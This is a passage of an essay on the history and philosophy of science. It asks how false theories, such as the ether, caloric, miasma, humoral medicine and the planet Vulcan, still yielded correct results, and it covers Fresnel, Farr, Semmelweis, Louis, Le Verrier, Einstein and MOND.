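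For vibrations in the plane of the rays, Fresnel applied the no-slip condition only to movement along the surface. But here the ether also moves in and out through the surface. In a real solid, that movement would have to match on both sides too, or the material would tear or overlap. In Fresnel's solution, it is *n*² times as large just outside the glass as just inside. When George Green worked out in the 1830s how waves reflect in an elastic solid, he got Fresnel's sine formula but not his tangent formula.

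In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a wave in the electric and magnetic fields. The part of the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, and the part perpendicular to the surface changes by a factor of *n*². So Fresnel's "movement of the ether" behaves exactly like the electric field. He got the right answer because he did not consistently treat the ether as a solid.

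Fresnel therefore needed much weaker premises than the ones he believed. He needed only that something vibrates at right angles to the ray, that its component along the surface is the same on both sides, and that the energy the wave carries is proportional to *n* times the square of its amplitude. All three are true of the electric field in glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the survival of Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory was Henri Poincaré's main example of relations that outlast theories about the things they relate.

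### The bright spot

Fresnel entered a theory of diffraction, the spreading of light round obstacles, in a prize competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. In 1818 he deduced from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment with a disc 2 millimetres wide and saw the spot. Giacomo Maraldi had reported such a spot in 1723, but his report had been forgotten.

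Fresnel's method treats every point on an advancing wave as a source of new ripples. To find the brightness at a point on a screen, we add up all the ripples that arrive there, and count those that arrive out of step as negative. Suppose we divide the wave into rings, each half a wavelength further from that point than the last. Ripples from neighbouring rings then arrive out of step. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the sizes of their contributions, which shrink slowly from ring to ring, the total is:

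*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₃ − *a*₄ + … ≈ ½*a*₁

A disc 2 millimetres wide, with a screen 1 metre behind it and parallel light falling on it, blocks about two rings. The total at the centre of the shadow is then:

*a*₃ − *a*₄ + *a*₅ − … ≈ ½*a*₃

Since *a*₃ is nearly as large as *a*₁, the centre is nearly as bright as it would be without the disc. Elsewhere in the shadow, some parts of the disc's edge are closer than others, so the ripples do not combine in this way.

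The calculation requires only that light has a wavelength and that its waves add and cancel. It does not specify what is vibrating, or in which direction. When Fresnel wrote his prize essay, he still thought of the ether as a fluid that vibrates along the direction the light travels, as air does in sound. By 1821 he had decided that light vibrates at right angles to that direction, which requires a very different sort of ether, but he did not have to change the calculation.

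### Fizeau's moving water

In 1810 Arago looked for signs of the Earth's movement through the ether. He expected a prism to bend starlight differently depending on whether the Earth was moving towards the star or away from it, but he found no difference. Fresnel explained this in 1818 by supposing that moving glass partly drags the ether along.

On his theory, the ether in glass is *n*² times as dense as the ether outside. He proposed that moving glass carries along only the extra ether, which is *n*² − 1 parts out of *n*², while the rest stays still. On average, then, the ether in the glass moves at a fraction *f* of the speed of the glass, where

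*f* = (*n*² − 1)/*n*² = 1 − 1/*n*²

Light traveling in the same direction as a material moving at speed *v* should have a speed of *c*/*n* + *fv*, where *c* is the speed of light in empty space. For water, *n* is about 1.33 and *f* is 0.44.

Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851. He split a beam of light and sent the two halves in opposite directions round a loop that included two tubes of flowing water, each about 1.5 metres long. One half travelled with the water in both tubes, and the other travelled against it. When the halves met again, they produced a pattern of light and dark bands, which shifted if one half was delayed relative to the other. If *L* is the length of a tube and *λ* is the wavelength, the shift as a fraction of the distance between bands is

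4*Ln*²*fv*/(*cλ*)

Fizeau's water flowed at about 7 metres per second. The shift should have been about 0.47 if the water dragged the ether completely, and about 0.21 with Fresnel's value of *f*. Fizeau observed 0.23. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more accurately in 1886 and found *f* to be 0.434.

But the water drags nothing. In Einstein's theory of relativity, speeds do not simply add, and the speed of the light is

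(*c*/*n* + *v*)/(1 + *v*/(*nc*)) ≈ *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²)

This is Fresnel's formula, without any ether.

Arago's result suggested a weaker and nearly true premise, that nobody can detect the Earth's movement by comparing light in glass with light in empty space. Fresnel could also have derived his formula from this premise. Suppose that the glass and the observer both move at speed *v* in the direction of the light. In the ether theory, the light crosses a length *L* of glass in the time *L*/(*c*/*n* − (1 − *f*)*v*), and the same length of empty space in *L*/(*c* − *v*). When *v* is small compared with *c*, the movement adds *Ln*²(1 − *f*)*v*/*c*² to the time in glass and *Lv*/*c*² to the time in empty space. The observer will notice nothing if these additions are equal, which requires *n*²(1 − *f*) = 1, or *f* = 1 − 1/*n*².

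Physicists could find a flaw in Fresnel's explanation without knowing about relativity. Glass and water slow blue light more than red, so *n* depends on colour. The same piece of glass would therefore have to drag the ether at a different speed for each colour.

### Were the false assumptions idle?

The philosopher Stathis Psillos uses cases like these to defend scientific realism. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*, he argues that the successes of the caloric theory never depended on the claim that heat is a material fluid. Physicists later abandoned that claim but kept the laws that had produced the successes. He adds that the leading scientists already distinguished the laws from the claim. Laplace and Lavoisier, for example, noted in 1783 that their measurements of specific heat did not depend on what heat was. Carnot's private notes,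 published long after his death in 1832, show that he came to think heat was a form of motion.

Hasok Chang disagrees in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), where he argues from the historical record that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. He also denies that a claim is likely to be true just because later theories have kept it.

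The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that scientists have been bad at telling which parts of their theories they needed. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), he quotes Lavoisier, who found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without "a real, material substance". Maxwell likewise insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some medium on the way. It is easy to call that medium, the ether, unnecessary now that we know physics can do without it. Stanford argues that if Lavoisier and Maxwell could not pick out the unnecessary parts of their theories, we have little reason to think we can do so with ours.

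Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle the dispute about caloric by showing which side has better interpreted what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black wrote about the nature of heat. Interpreting their writings correctly might show how cautious the two men were, but to find out whether a particular derivation needed caloric, we have to go through its steps.

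Psillos has the stronger argument about the bright spot. Fresnel changed his mind about how the ether vibrates without having to change his calculation, so anyone in 1821 could have seen that the calculation supported neither view. Maxwell's conviction that energy needs a medium does not contradict this, because it was a belief about what waves in general must be like, and no step in the calculation uses it.

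Laplace's 1823 calculation on sound also supports Psillos. Chang's description fits the earlier versions better, because in those Laplace needed his views about caloric to get any value for *γ*. But those views led him to misinterpret a measurement that was itself wrong.

Light in moving water is a harder case, because Fresnel's formula came directly from his account of the dragged ether, and Fizeau's result seemed to confirm both. But Fizeau wrote that his experiment supported the formula, and that the idea behind it was so strange that physicists should want further evidence before accepting it. Half a century before relativity, he had separated the reliable part of the theory from the doubtful part, which Stanford thinks we cannot count on scientists to do.

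Carnot's argument is the strongest example for Chang and Stanford. Psillos may be right that Carnot did not need heat to be a fluid, but Carnot did need the amount of heat to stay the same, and that is false too. By Psillos's own test, a premise is indispensable if the prediction fails without it and no other available premise could replace it. Thomson's premise could have replaced Carnot's, but nobody had proposed it in 1824. Thomson himself had trouble separating Carnot's theory from caloric. According to Mendoza's *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, Thomson found Joule's results hard to accept because he was convinced that Carnot was right and Carnot's theory was based on caloric.

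Many careful measurements supported Carnot's false premise that heat is conserved. When people mix hot and cold water, the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains. The amount of heat does stay the same as long as nothing does any work. Carnot extended the rule to engines, where it fails, but the engines of his day turned only a few percent of their heat into work, so the missing heat was easy to overlook. A cautious physicist in 1824 who trusted only the well-tested premises that Carnot's argument needed would have trusted this one.

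## Why miasma and humoral medicine sometimes worked

Carnot and Fresnel reached correct results by calculation, but doctors and sanitary reformers could rarely calculate. They chose a remedy to suit what they thought caused a disease, and kept it if people seemed to get better. According to the *miasma* theory, rotting matter gives off foul air that makes people ill. According to *humoral* medicine, which is much older, illness comes from an imbalance among four fluids in the body. Both theories are false, yet reformers who believed in miasma saved many lives, and a few humoral treatments did some good.

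### Acting on the wrong cause

Human waste in a street smells, and it can also seep into the drinking water. The bacteria that cause cholera leave the body in the waste of infected people and reach new victims mainly through water. Filth therefore causes both the smell and the disease, but the smell itself doesn't cause cholera. People who believe in miasma notice that the smelliest streets have the most cholera, and they clear away the filth to get rid of the smell, which also makes the water cleaner.

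A hypothetical town has 100 filthy streets and 100 clean ones, each with 100 residents and its own well. Sewage has contaminated 80 of the wells in the filthy streets and 10 in the clean ones. In an epidemic, cholera kills 5 residents of every street with a contaminated well and nobody elsewhere. The filthy streets have 400 deaths and the clean ones have 50, so smell is a good predictor of cholera. Carting the filth away would leave the filthy streets with only 10 contaminated wells, the same number as the clean ones.

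| What the town does | Smelly streets | Contaminated wells | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 450 |
| Carts the filth away | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Covers up the smell | 0 | 90 | 450 |
| Flushes the filth into a stream that feeds 160 of the wells | 0 | 160 | 800 |

A town that had only ever carted its filth away would have no reason to doubt that smell caused cholera. If the theory were true, covering up the smell or flushing the filth into the stream would work as well as carting, but covering up the smell saves nobody and flushing nearly doubles the deaths.

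The theory could also lead people to blame something unrelated to the disease. Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory* (2025) describes how the physician Benjamin Rush blamed Philadelphia's yellow fever epidemic of 1793 on the stench from a cargo of rotting coffee. Mosquitoes spread yellow fever, so removing the coffee could not have stopped the epidemic.

### Chadwick and the London sewers

Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer and civil servant, led the campaign for sanitary reform in Britain. In 1842 he reported that labourers and their families in Manchester died at an average age of 17, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. He blamed foul air from undrained streets, and proposed to carry waste away from houses in pipes flushed with water. Nursing Clio quotes his summary of the theory, "all smell is disease", and points out that it was neither accurate nor complete. The drains that the theory led him to recommend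 still reduced cholera and typhoid wherever they kept sewage out of the drinking water.

Acting on miasma theory did not work in London. In the late 1840s, Chadwick and his fellow sewer commissioners encouraged households to replace cesspits with drains, and flushed the sewers into the Thames. Several companies pumped drinking water from the same part of the river. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849. Nobody knows how many would have lived if the waste had stayed in the cesspits, but the flushing certainly added sewage to the drinking water.

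In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly bear to work beside it. They quickly voted to fund a network of sewers designed by the engineer Joseph Bazalgette. These ran parallel to the river, caught the sewage before it reached the Thames, and released it more than ten miles downstream of London Bridge. Parliament wanted to remove the smell, but the sewers also protected the water supply.

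London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, mostly affected the East End, where the new sewers were not yet finished. According to the University of Pittsburgh, people who drank from the Old Ford reservoir there died at an extremely high rate. The sewers only partly explain the end of cholera in London, because an Act of 1852 had already made the water companies stop drawing from the dirtiest part of the river.

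### Farr's law of elevation

William Farr, who ran the statistics at the office that registered deaths in England and Wales, held a more elaborate version of the miasma theory. He thought rotting matter could set off a similar process in the blood, as yeast sets off fermentation, and he called such diseases *zymotic*, from the Greek for fermentation. If miasma rises from wet, filthy ground and thins out as it spreads upwards, people who live higher up should breathe less of it. *Structural realism beyond physics* (Tulodziecki, 2016) describes how Farr tested this prediction against the cholera deaths of 1849.

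Farr grouped the districts of London by their height above the Thames at high water. He noticed that the death rate on the third "terrace", 40 to 60 feet up, was a third of the rate on the lowest, and that on the sixth it was a sixth. He then found a formula. If *c* is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a height of *e* feet, and *c*′ is the number at some other height *e*′, then

*c* = *c*′ × (*e*′ + *a*)/(*e* + *a*)

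where *a* is a constant. At 90 feet there were 22 deaths per 10,000, and at the level of the river there were 177. Putting these into the formula gives 177*a* = 22(90 + *a*), so *a* is about 12.8. Farr used 13, which makes the formula *c* = 2266/(*e* + 13).

| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000, observed | Deaths per 10,000, by formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 174 |
| 10 | 102 | 99 |
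| 30 | 65 | 53 |
| 50 | 34 | 36 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 17 | 20 |
| 350 | 7 | 6 |

The match is impressive, but the rows for 0 and 90 feet had to agree because Farr used them to set the constant. The miasma theory predicted fewer deaths higher up, but not how many fewer. Farr suggested afterwards that the 13 feet might be the average height above the ground at which people lived. He also checked the law against smaller sub-districts, but these contained the same deaths. The health officer of Liverpool provided a more independent test when he grouped his own city's districts by height and found the same pattern.

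The pattern was real because low ground was hard to drain, so waste from the higher streets collected there and soaked into the wells. Many low districts also drank from the Thames. The University of Pittsburgh notes that, in Farr's own figures, mortality was especially high among customers of the Southwark and Vauxhall company and the Lambeth company, which took their water directly from the river. The six districts that drank Thames water taken further upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, had few deaths. Friendly (2021), in *Vital Statistics*, replots Farr's data separately for each water source and writes of "the transcendent effect of water". The physician John Snow was already arguing that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the waste of other patients.

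### Should a realist have believed in miasma?

In *Against Selective Realism(s)*, Tulodziecki (2016) uses this case against selective realists, who trust only the parts of a theory responsible for its success. She argues that the miasma theory made novel predictions, since Farr's data did not exist when its supporters formulated it. Another of her examples comes from the chemist Robert Angus Smith, who shook samples of air with distilled water and measured how much organic matter the water picked up. The theory implied that the air in unhealthy places would contain more of this matter. Smith found up to 22 times as much in some parts of Manchester as in others, and the dirtiest air was in the districts with the highest death rates.

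According to Tulodziecki, these predictions depended on three claims:

1. Rotting matter gives off organic material that causes disease.
2. This material hangs in the air.
3. The air carries it to people.

She argues that the predictions depend on each of the three claims. She also thinks that nobody could have replaced these claims with weaker ones, because they already said so little about what the material was. Later medicine kept none of them, so a selective realist in 1852 would have had to believe in something that does not exist.

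Realists reply to arguments of this kind that a claim can help a theory make predictions and still not deserve belief, as Vickers (2017) argues in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (the pessimistic meta-induction). Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, gives the example of a theory that a demigod lives inside every massive body and pulls on the others with exactly the force in Newton's law. The theory's predictions depend only on the force, so their success gives no reason to believe in the demigods.

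We can apply this to Farr by weakening the claim about air to "something harmful comes from filth, and people who live lower down take in more of it". The weaker claim still implies fewer deaths higher up. Tulodziecki quotes Farr as writing that the amount of organic matter varies with height "in the atmosphere we breathe, and in the waters". In the same report, Farr left open whether the poison entered the body in air or in water. Smith's results can also be explained without miasma, because they follow if filth fouls the air and also makes people ill by some other route.

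So I think Tulodziecki is wrong that the claims could not be weakened.

The weaker claim is also roughly true, although fresh sewage is as dangerous as rotting sewage. The remaining difficulty is that scientists cannot tell in advance which parts of a theory are essential. Alai accepts this but denies that realists have to provide a way to do so. Farr kept an open mind about water, but the commissioners who flushed the sewers trusted the false part of the theory.

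Farr's formula is also a problem for structural realists, who expect a successful theory's equations to survive, as Fresnel's have, because the formula is no longer used. Tulodziecki concludes that structural realists need to explain what counts as structure outside physics, but she does not treat the case as an outright refutation. Structural realists could reasonably exclude Farr's formula, because it summarised the drains and water supply of one city in one year, and Farr expected the figures to differ elsewhere.

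### Semmelweis and the smell of corpses

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternating days. Doctors and medical students worked in the first clinic, and midwives in the second. Many more women died of childbed fever in the first. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician, saw that miasma could not explain the difference, since the adjacent clinics shared the same air.

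In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut his finger during an autopsy. The autopsy on Kolletschka showed the same changes as in the women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying particles from corpses on their hands, because they often went straight from autopsies to the maternity ward. Midwives did no autopsies. In May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. His book of 1861 gives these death rates:

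| Period | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 to 1846 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 1848, the first full year of washing | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The rate in the first clinic fell from 18.3 percent in April 1847 to 2.4 percent in June and 1.2 percent in July.

Semmelweis chose chlorine because it removed the smell of corpses from the hands, which soap did not. Smell was a useful guide here, as it was with the sewers, because chlorine also kills the bacteria that cause the fever. He was right that hands carried the disease and that washing could prevent it, but he thought the cause was decaying animal matter. At first he blamed only corpses, but he widened the theory in October 1847, after doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer, washed only with soap, and then examined 12 others, of whom 11 died.

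Ignaz Semmelweis thought childbed fever was caused by decaying matter, which in a minority of cases formed inside the patient's own body. His theory did not predict that a midwife with a sore throat could pass on the bacteria responsible without having touched anything decaying.

### The four humours

Humoral physicians believed that the body contained blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Each had two qualities; blood, for example, was hot and wet, and black bile was cold and dry. A physician might blame a fever on too much blood and open a vein. Physicians also gave drugs to cause vomiting or diarrhoea, and changed patients' diets. *Once upon a time, inflammation* traces support for bloodletting from Hippocrates and Galen to the French royal physicians. One of these, Ambroise Paré, bled a young man 27 times in four days.

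Some of these treatments helped for reasons unrelated to humours. From at least the sixth century, physicians gave gout patients purges made from plants related to the autumn crocus, believing the diarrhoea drew a harmful humour out of the body. The plants contain colchicine, which doctors still prescribe because it reduces inflammation in the joint. Doctors also still remove blood from people whose bodies store too much iron. In 1836 a reviewer of the French physician Pierre Louis reported in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* that bleeding quickly relieved breathlessness in patients with diseased heart valves. This is plausible, because a failing heart lets blood back up in the lungs, and removing some lowers the pressure.

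Much of humoral medicine's success was probably only apparent, because patients recovered on their own far more often than treatment cured them. If two thirds of patients survive an illness, a doctor who bleeds all of them will usually see recovery follow bleeding. Without untreated patients for comparison, he cannot tell whether bleeding raised or lowered the number who survived. Laudan put humoral medicine on his list of successful false theories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone would rank it with current theories, because the evidence for them is much stronger.

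### Louis counts his patients

Louis wanted doctors to replace words such as "frequently" with numbers. In a book published in 1835, he analysed 78 patients who had been healthy until they caught pneumonia. Their doctors bled all of them, usually taking 10 to 15 ounces at a time, which is slightly less than a modern blood donation. Louis therefore had no untreated patients, but he could compare those first bled early with those first bled late.

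| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Average illness among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 (44%) | 17 days |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 (25%) | 20 days |

If bleeding could cut pneumonia short, as most doctors believed, early bleeding should have saved lives. Instead, a larger share of the patients bled early died, a result Louis called "frightful, and in appearance absurd". He did not conclude that early bleeding killed people, because the early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty. With groups this small, a gap this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten. The comparison leaves out one other patient, who died.

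Another weakness of the comparison is that patients had to survive at least four days to be in the late group, so anyone who died sooner counted against early bleeding. Similarly, patients with short illnesses were less likely to be bled late, which could explain some or all of the three days that early bleeding seemed to save. A second group of 29 patients, who lost more blood at each bleeding, showed a similar difference of about three days. Louis concluded only that bleeding had much less effect on pneumonia than doctors thought.

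Louis also explained why doctors had come to believe in the treatment. The rust-coloured phlegm typical of pneumonia cleared up soonest after a late bleeding, because by then the disease was nearly over. Early bleeding could also bring relief without stopping the disease. He described a young man who lost 25 ounces of blood within a day of falling ill. By the next morning, the patient had less pain and a slower pulse, and many of those present thought he was cured. But Louis examined his chest and found that the inflammation had spread, and the young man did not begin to recover until the ninth or tenth day.

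## Mercury's orbit and the search for the planet Vulcan

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain why Mercury strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity implied. He kept the law and worked out what unseen matter could be pulling the planet off course. He had good reason to trust this method, because he had used it to predict the position of Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. His work on Mercury led astronomers to spend half a century looking for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

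### Neptune

By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly departing from its predicted path. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Le Verrier's list of suggested explanations. The ether might be slowing Uranus down, or a large moon or an unknown planet might be pulling on it. Some even wondered whether Newton's law was slightly inaccurate so far from the Sun.

Le Verrier used the errors in Uranus's position over the decades to work out where the unknown planet was, since it would speed Uranus up as Uranus approached it and slow Uranus down afterwards. On 18 September 1846 he sent his prediction to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, and Galle found Neptune on the day the letter arrived. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) gives the predicted longitude as 326°32′ and the observed longitude as 327°24′. A random guess would come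 that close only about once in 200 tries.

Le Verrier was much less accurate about Neptune's orbit. He gave it a period of 217 years, which by Kepler's rule puts Neptune, on average, 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) gives the true figure as 30. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce at first denied that Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated. After working out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton, he changed his mind about whether it could explain the motion of Uranus. Le Verrier got the direction right because his calculated orbit was fairly close to the real one during the years that mattered most. He also made the planet about twice as heavy as it is, which partly made up for putting it too far away.

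### The budget for Mercury

A planet's *perihelion* is the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. If only the Sun pulled on Mercury, and its pull weakened exactly with the square of the distance, Mercury would retrace the same ellipse for ever. But over many years, each of the other planets acts roughly like a ring of matter spread round its own orbit, and pulls Mercury slightly outwards. Mercury therefore goes a little more than once round the Sun between one perihelion and the next, so the whole ellipse slowly turns. Astronomers call this turning the *advance* of the perihelion.

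In 1859, Le Verrier added up the other planets' effects on Mercury's orbit. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) lists his results, and Berche and Medina give later figures by the astronomer Gerald Clemence. Both sets of figures are in arcseconds per century.

| Cause | Le Verrier | Clemence |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 280.6 | 277.9 |
| Earth | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Mars | 2.6 | 2.5 |
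| Jupiter | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| Saturn | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Uranus | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neptune | not listed | under 0.1 |
| All planets | 526.7 | 531.5 |
| Unexplained | 38 | 42.6 |

The table leaves out a further 5,026 arcseconds that come from the slow turning of the Earth's axis and have nothing to do with Mercury.

The unexplained part is about a fiftieth of the Moon's apparent width per century. Le Verrier could detect it because Mercury sometimes crosses the face of the Sun, and astronomers can time these *transits* precisely. He used 14 of them, along with 397 other observations made in Paris. Simon Newcomb repeated the work in 1882 with more data and got 43 arcseconds per century.

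### Looking for Vulcan

Le Verrier calculated that a planet about halfway between Mercury and the Sun could cause the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion if it was roughly as heavy as Mercury. But such a planet would be very bright, and he asked why nobody had noticed it during a total eclipse or seen it cross the Sun. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that on 26 March 1859 he had watched a small round spot take an hour and 17 minutes to cross part of the Sun. As PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* recounts, Le Verrier turned up unannounced on 31 December, questioned him for an hour and came away convinced. He calculated that the new planet orbited the Sun in just under 20 days and should cross its face two to four times a year. Another astronomer combined Lescarbault's report with old sightings and predicted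 a transit between 29 March and 7 April 1860. Observers in Melbourne, Sydney and Madras watched for it but saw nothing.

Lescarbault's object was also much too small to explain the advance, with a mass usually estimated at a seventeenth of Mercury's. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) finds that even in the most favourable orbit, a single planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, about 27 times that estimate. Even if Lescarbault had seen a planet, most of the advance would still have needed another explanation.

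*A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes the best-known sightings, which came during the American eclipse of July 1878. James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, had memorised the stars near the Sun and saw two reddish ones that he could not account for. Lewis Swift also reported an unknown star. But when both men corrected their positions, these no longer matched, so accepting both reports would have meant accepting four new planets. Watson's telescope had no proper scales, and he had marked its direction in pencil on cardboard circles. His rival Christian Peters argued that this method was too crude and that Watson had seen two ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer, and most astronomers agreed.

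Photographs eventually provided a better test, because astronomers could check them at leisure. The Lick Observatory in California took special cameras to the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908. Cloud or dust spoiled most of the first two attempts. In 1908 the cameras recorded 300 stars, the faintest about a sixteenth as bright as the dimmest visible to the naked eye, and all of them were already known.

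### A ring, a flattened Sun and dust

These photographs could not rule out very small bodies. But a planet's mass has more surface when it is split into small bodies, so it reflects more sunlight. Sheehan and Misch report that a recent spacecraft search found nothing larger than 5.7 kilometres across inside Mercury's orbit. If the missing mass were in bodies of that size, as dense as Mercury, there would be about a billion of them. Their total reflecting surface would be more than a thousand times Mercury's, and they would be closer to the Sun, so we would see them as a bright glow.

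The Sun could have caused the advance if it bulged at the equator, because a flattened body's pull does not weaken exactly with the square of the distance. To produce 43 arcseconds, the Sun's apparent radius would have to be about half an arcsecond greater at the equator than at the poles. Astronomers who measured its disc found no such bulge. In Clemence's list of contributions to the advance, the Sun's shape accounts for about 0.01 arcseconds.

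The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the missing matter was dust. Dust near the Sun does exist, and causes a faint glow called the zodiacal light. Seeliger could choose how much dust to put in each region, which made it easier to fit the planets' motions, and Newcomb was satisfied that this could save Newton's law. But the dust visible as the zodiacal light has far less than a millionth of Mercury's mass. Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer who worked with Einstein, published a critique of Seeliger's explanation in 1915.

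### Changing the exponent

In 1894 Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, tried changing Newton's law of gravity instead. In Newton's law, the force falls as 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance. Hall replaced the 2 with 2.00000016.

We can check this with a result that Newton proved. If the force falls as 1/*r*ⁿ and the orbit is nearly circular, the angle from one perihelion to the next is 2π/√(3 − *n*). When *n* is 2, this is 2π, a complete turn. When *n* is 2 + *δ*, for very small *δ*, it is about 2π + π*δ*. Hall's *δ* of 0.00000016 therefore adds 5.03 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

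That agreement was no evidence for Hall's law, because he had chosen the exponent to produce it. But the law should also apply to the Moon's orbit round the Earth. The Moon orbits about 1,337 times a century, so its closest point to the Earth should advance by an extra 139 arcseconds in that time. Astronomers knew the Moon's motion well enough to rule this out.

### Einstein's calculation

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate his paper. If *x* is 1/*r* and *φ* is the planet's angle round the Sun, the orbit obeys

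(*dx*/*dφ*)² = 2*A*/*B*² + (*α*/*B*²)*x* − *x*² + *αx*³

Here *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the planet's energy and on how fast it sweeps out area, and *α* is 2*GM*/*c*², about 3 kilometres for the Sun. *G* is Newton's constant of gravitation, *M* is the Sun's mass and *c* is the speed of light. Newton's theory gives the same equation without the last term, which acts like a slight extra pull close to the Sun. Because of it, the perihelion advances in each orbit by

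6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *a* is half the longest diameter of the orbit and *e* is its eccentricity. For Mercury:

1. *GM* is 1.327 × 10²⁰ in metres and seconds, so the top of the fraction is 2.50 × 10²¹.
2. *c* is 2.998 × 10⁸, *a* is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ and *e* is 0.2056, so the bottom is 4.98 × 10²⁷.
3. Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit.
4. Over 415 orbits, this comes to 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 arcseconds.

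Einstein compared this figure with an observed excess of 45 ± 5 arcseconds. He could not adjust any quantity in the formula to improve the fit, because astronomers and physicists had already measured them all.

The formula also explains why Hall's exponent worked for Mercury. At Mercury's distance, the pull in Einstein's theory weakens as if the exponent were 2 + 6*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)), which is 2.00000016. But the excess over 2 is smaller for planets further from the Sun, whereas Hall's was the same everywhere. The two laws therefore predict different extra advances for the other planets, again in arcseconds per century:

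| Planet | Hall's law | Einstein's theory | Value Einstein quoted from astronomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 | 45 |
| Earth | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Mars | 6 | 1 | 9 |

Berche and Medina write that Hall's exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. By modern measurements it did, but in 1915 his law appeared to fit the Earth and Mars better than Einstein's theory did. Einstein replied that the measurements for these two planets deserved little weight, because their orbits are so nearly circular that the perihelion is hard to locate. Later measurements supported him, and the accepted figure for the Earth is now 3.8 arcseconds per century.

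Einstein had not always required his theories to explain Mercury. According to Janssen and Renn, he and his friend Michele Besso made the same calculation in 1913 with an earlier version of the theory and could account for only 18 arcseconds. Einstein did not publish the result and kept working on that version for two more years. In his book *Relativity*, he dismissed the Newtonian explanations of Mercury's advance as improbable and "devised solely" for that purpose. Some of his critics went on promoting Vulcan, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), and a few later eclipse expeditions looked for it.

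### Could anyone have known in 1860?

An astronomer in 1860 had good reason to suspect an unseen planet before questioning Newton's law. The law had worked almost everywhere, and people who had doubted it because of Uranus's orbit had been wrong.

He could still have seen that the case for Vulcan was weaker than the case for Neptune. The errors in Uranus's position had changed from decade to decade, which let Le Verrier work out where to point a telescope. Mercury's advance was a single steady number. Many combinations of mass and distance would produce it, and it didn't show where the planet was on its orbit. It was also easier to explain why earlier astronomers had missed Neptune. Neptune is faint and slow, so people could easily have mistaken it for a star, and several had. Vulcan had to be heavy and close to the Sun, and Le Verrier himself thought that somebody should have seen such a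 planet. Anyone who compared the mass of Lescarbault's object with the mass Le Verrier needed could also tell that the sighting did not solve the problem.

These are reasons to doubt the planet, but not Newton's law. Le Verrier's ring of small bodies had not yet failed any serious test, and nobody had a better law. In hindsight, Mercury was the obvious place for the law to fail, because it is the fastest planet and the closest to the Sun. But in 1860 it was also obvious that undiscovered matter could be hidden there by the Sun's glare. The case against unseen matter grew only as the searches failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later proposed standards for judging when a theory has needed too many added assumptions of this kind to save it.

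### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

Astronomers now face a similar choice about galaxies. If most of a galaxy's mass were where its visible matter is, stars and gas far from the center should orbit at a speed *v* = √(*GM*/*r*), where *M* is now the galaxy's mass. The speed should halve when the distance quadruples, but in many galaxies it hardly falls.

Most astronomers explain this by *dark matter*, which neither gives off nor absorbs light and extends far beyond the visible galaxy. The main alternative is *MOND* (modified Newtonian dynamics), which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in the early 1980s. On his proposal, Newton's law holds until the acceleration *g* that it predicts falls well below a critical value *a*₀, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The true acceleration is then √(*ga*₀). Since *g* is *GM*/*r*², a circular orbit requires

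*v*²/*r* = √(*GMa*₀)/*r*

so *v*⁴ = *GMa*₀. The distance has dropped out, and the speed stays the same however far out we go.

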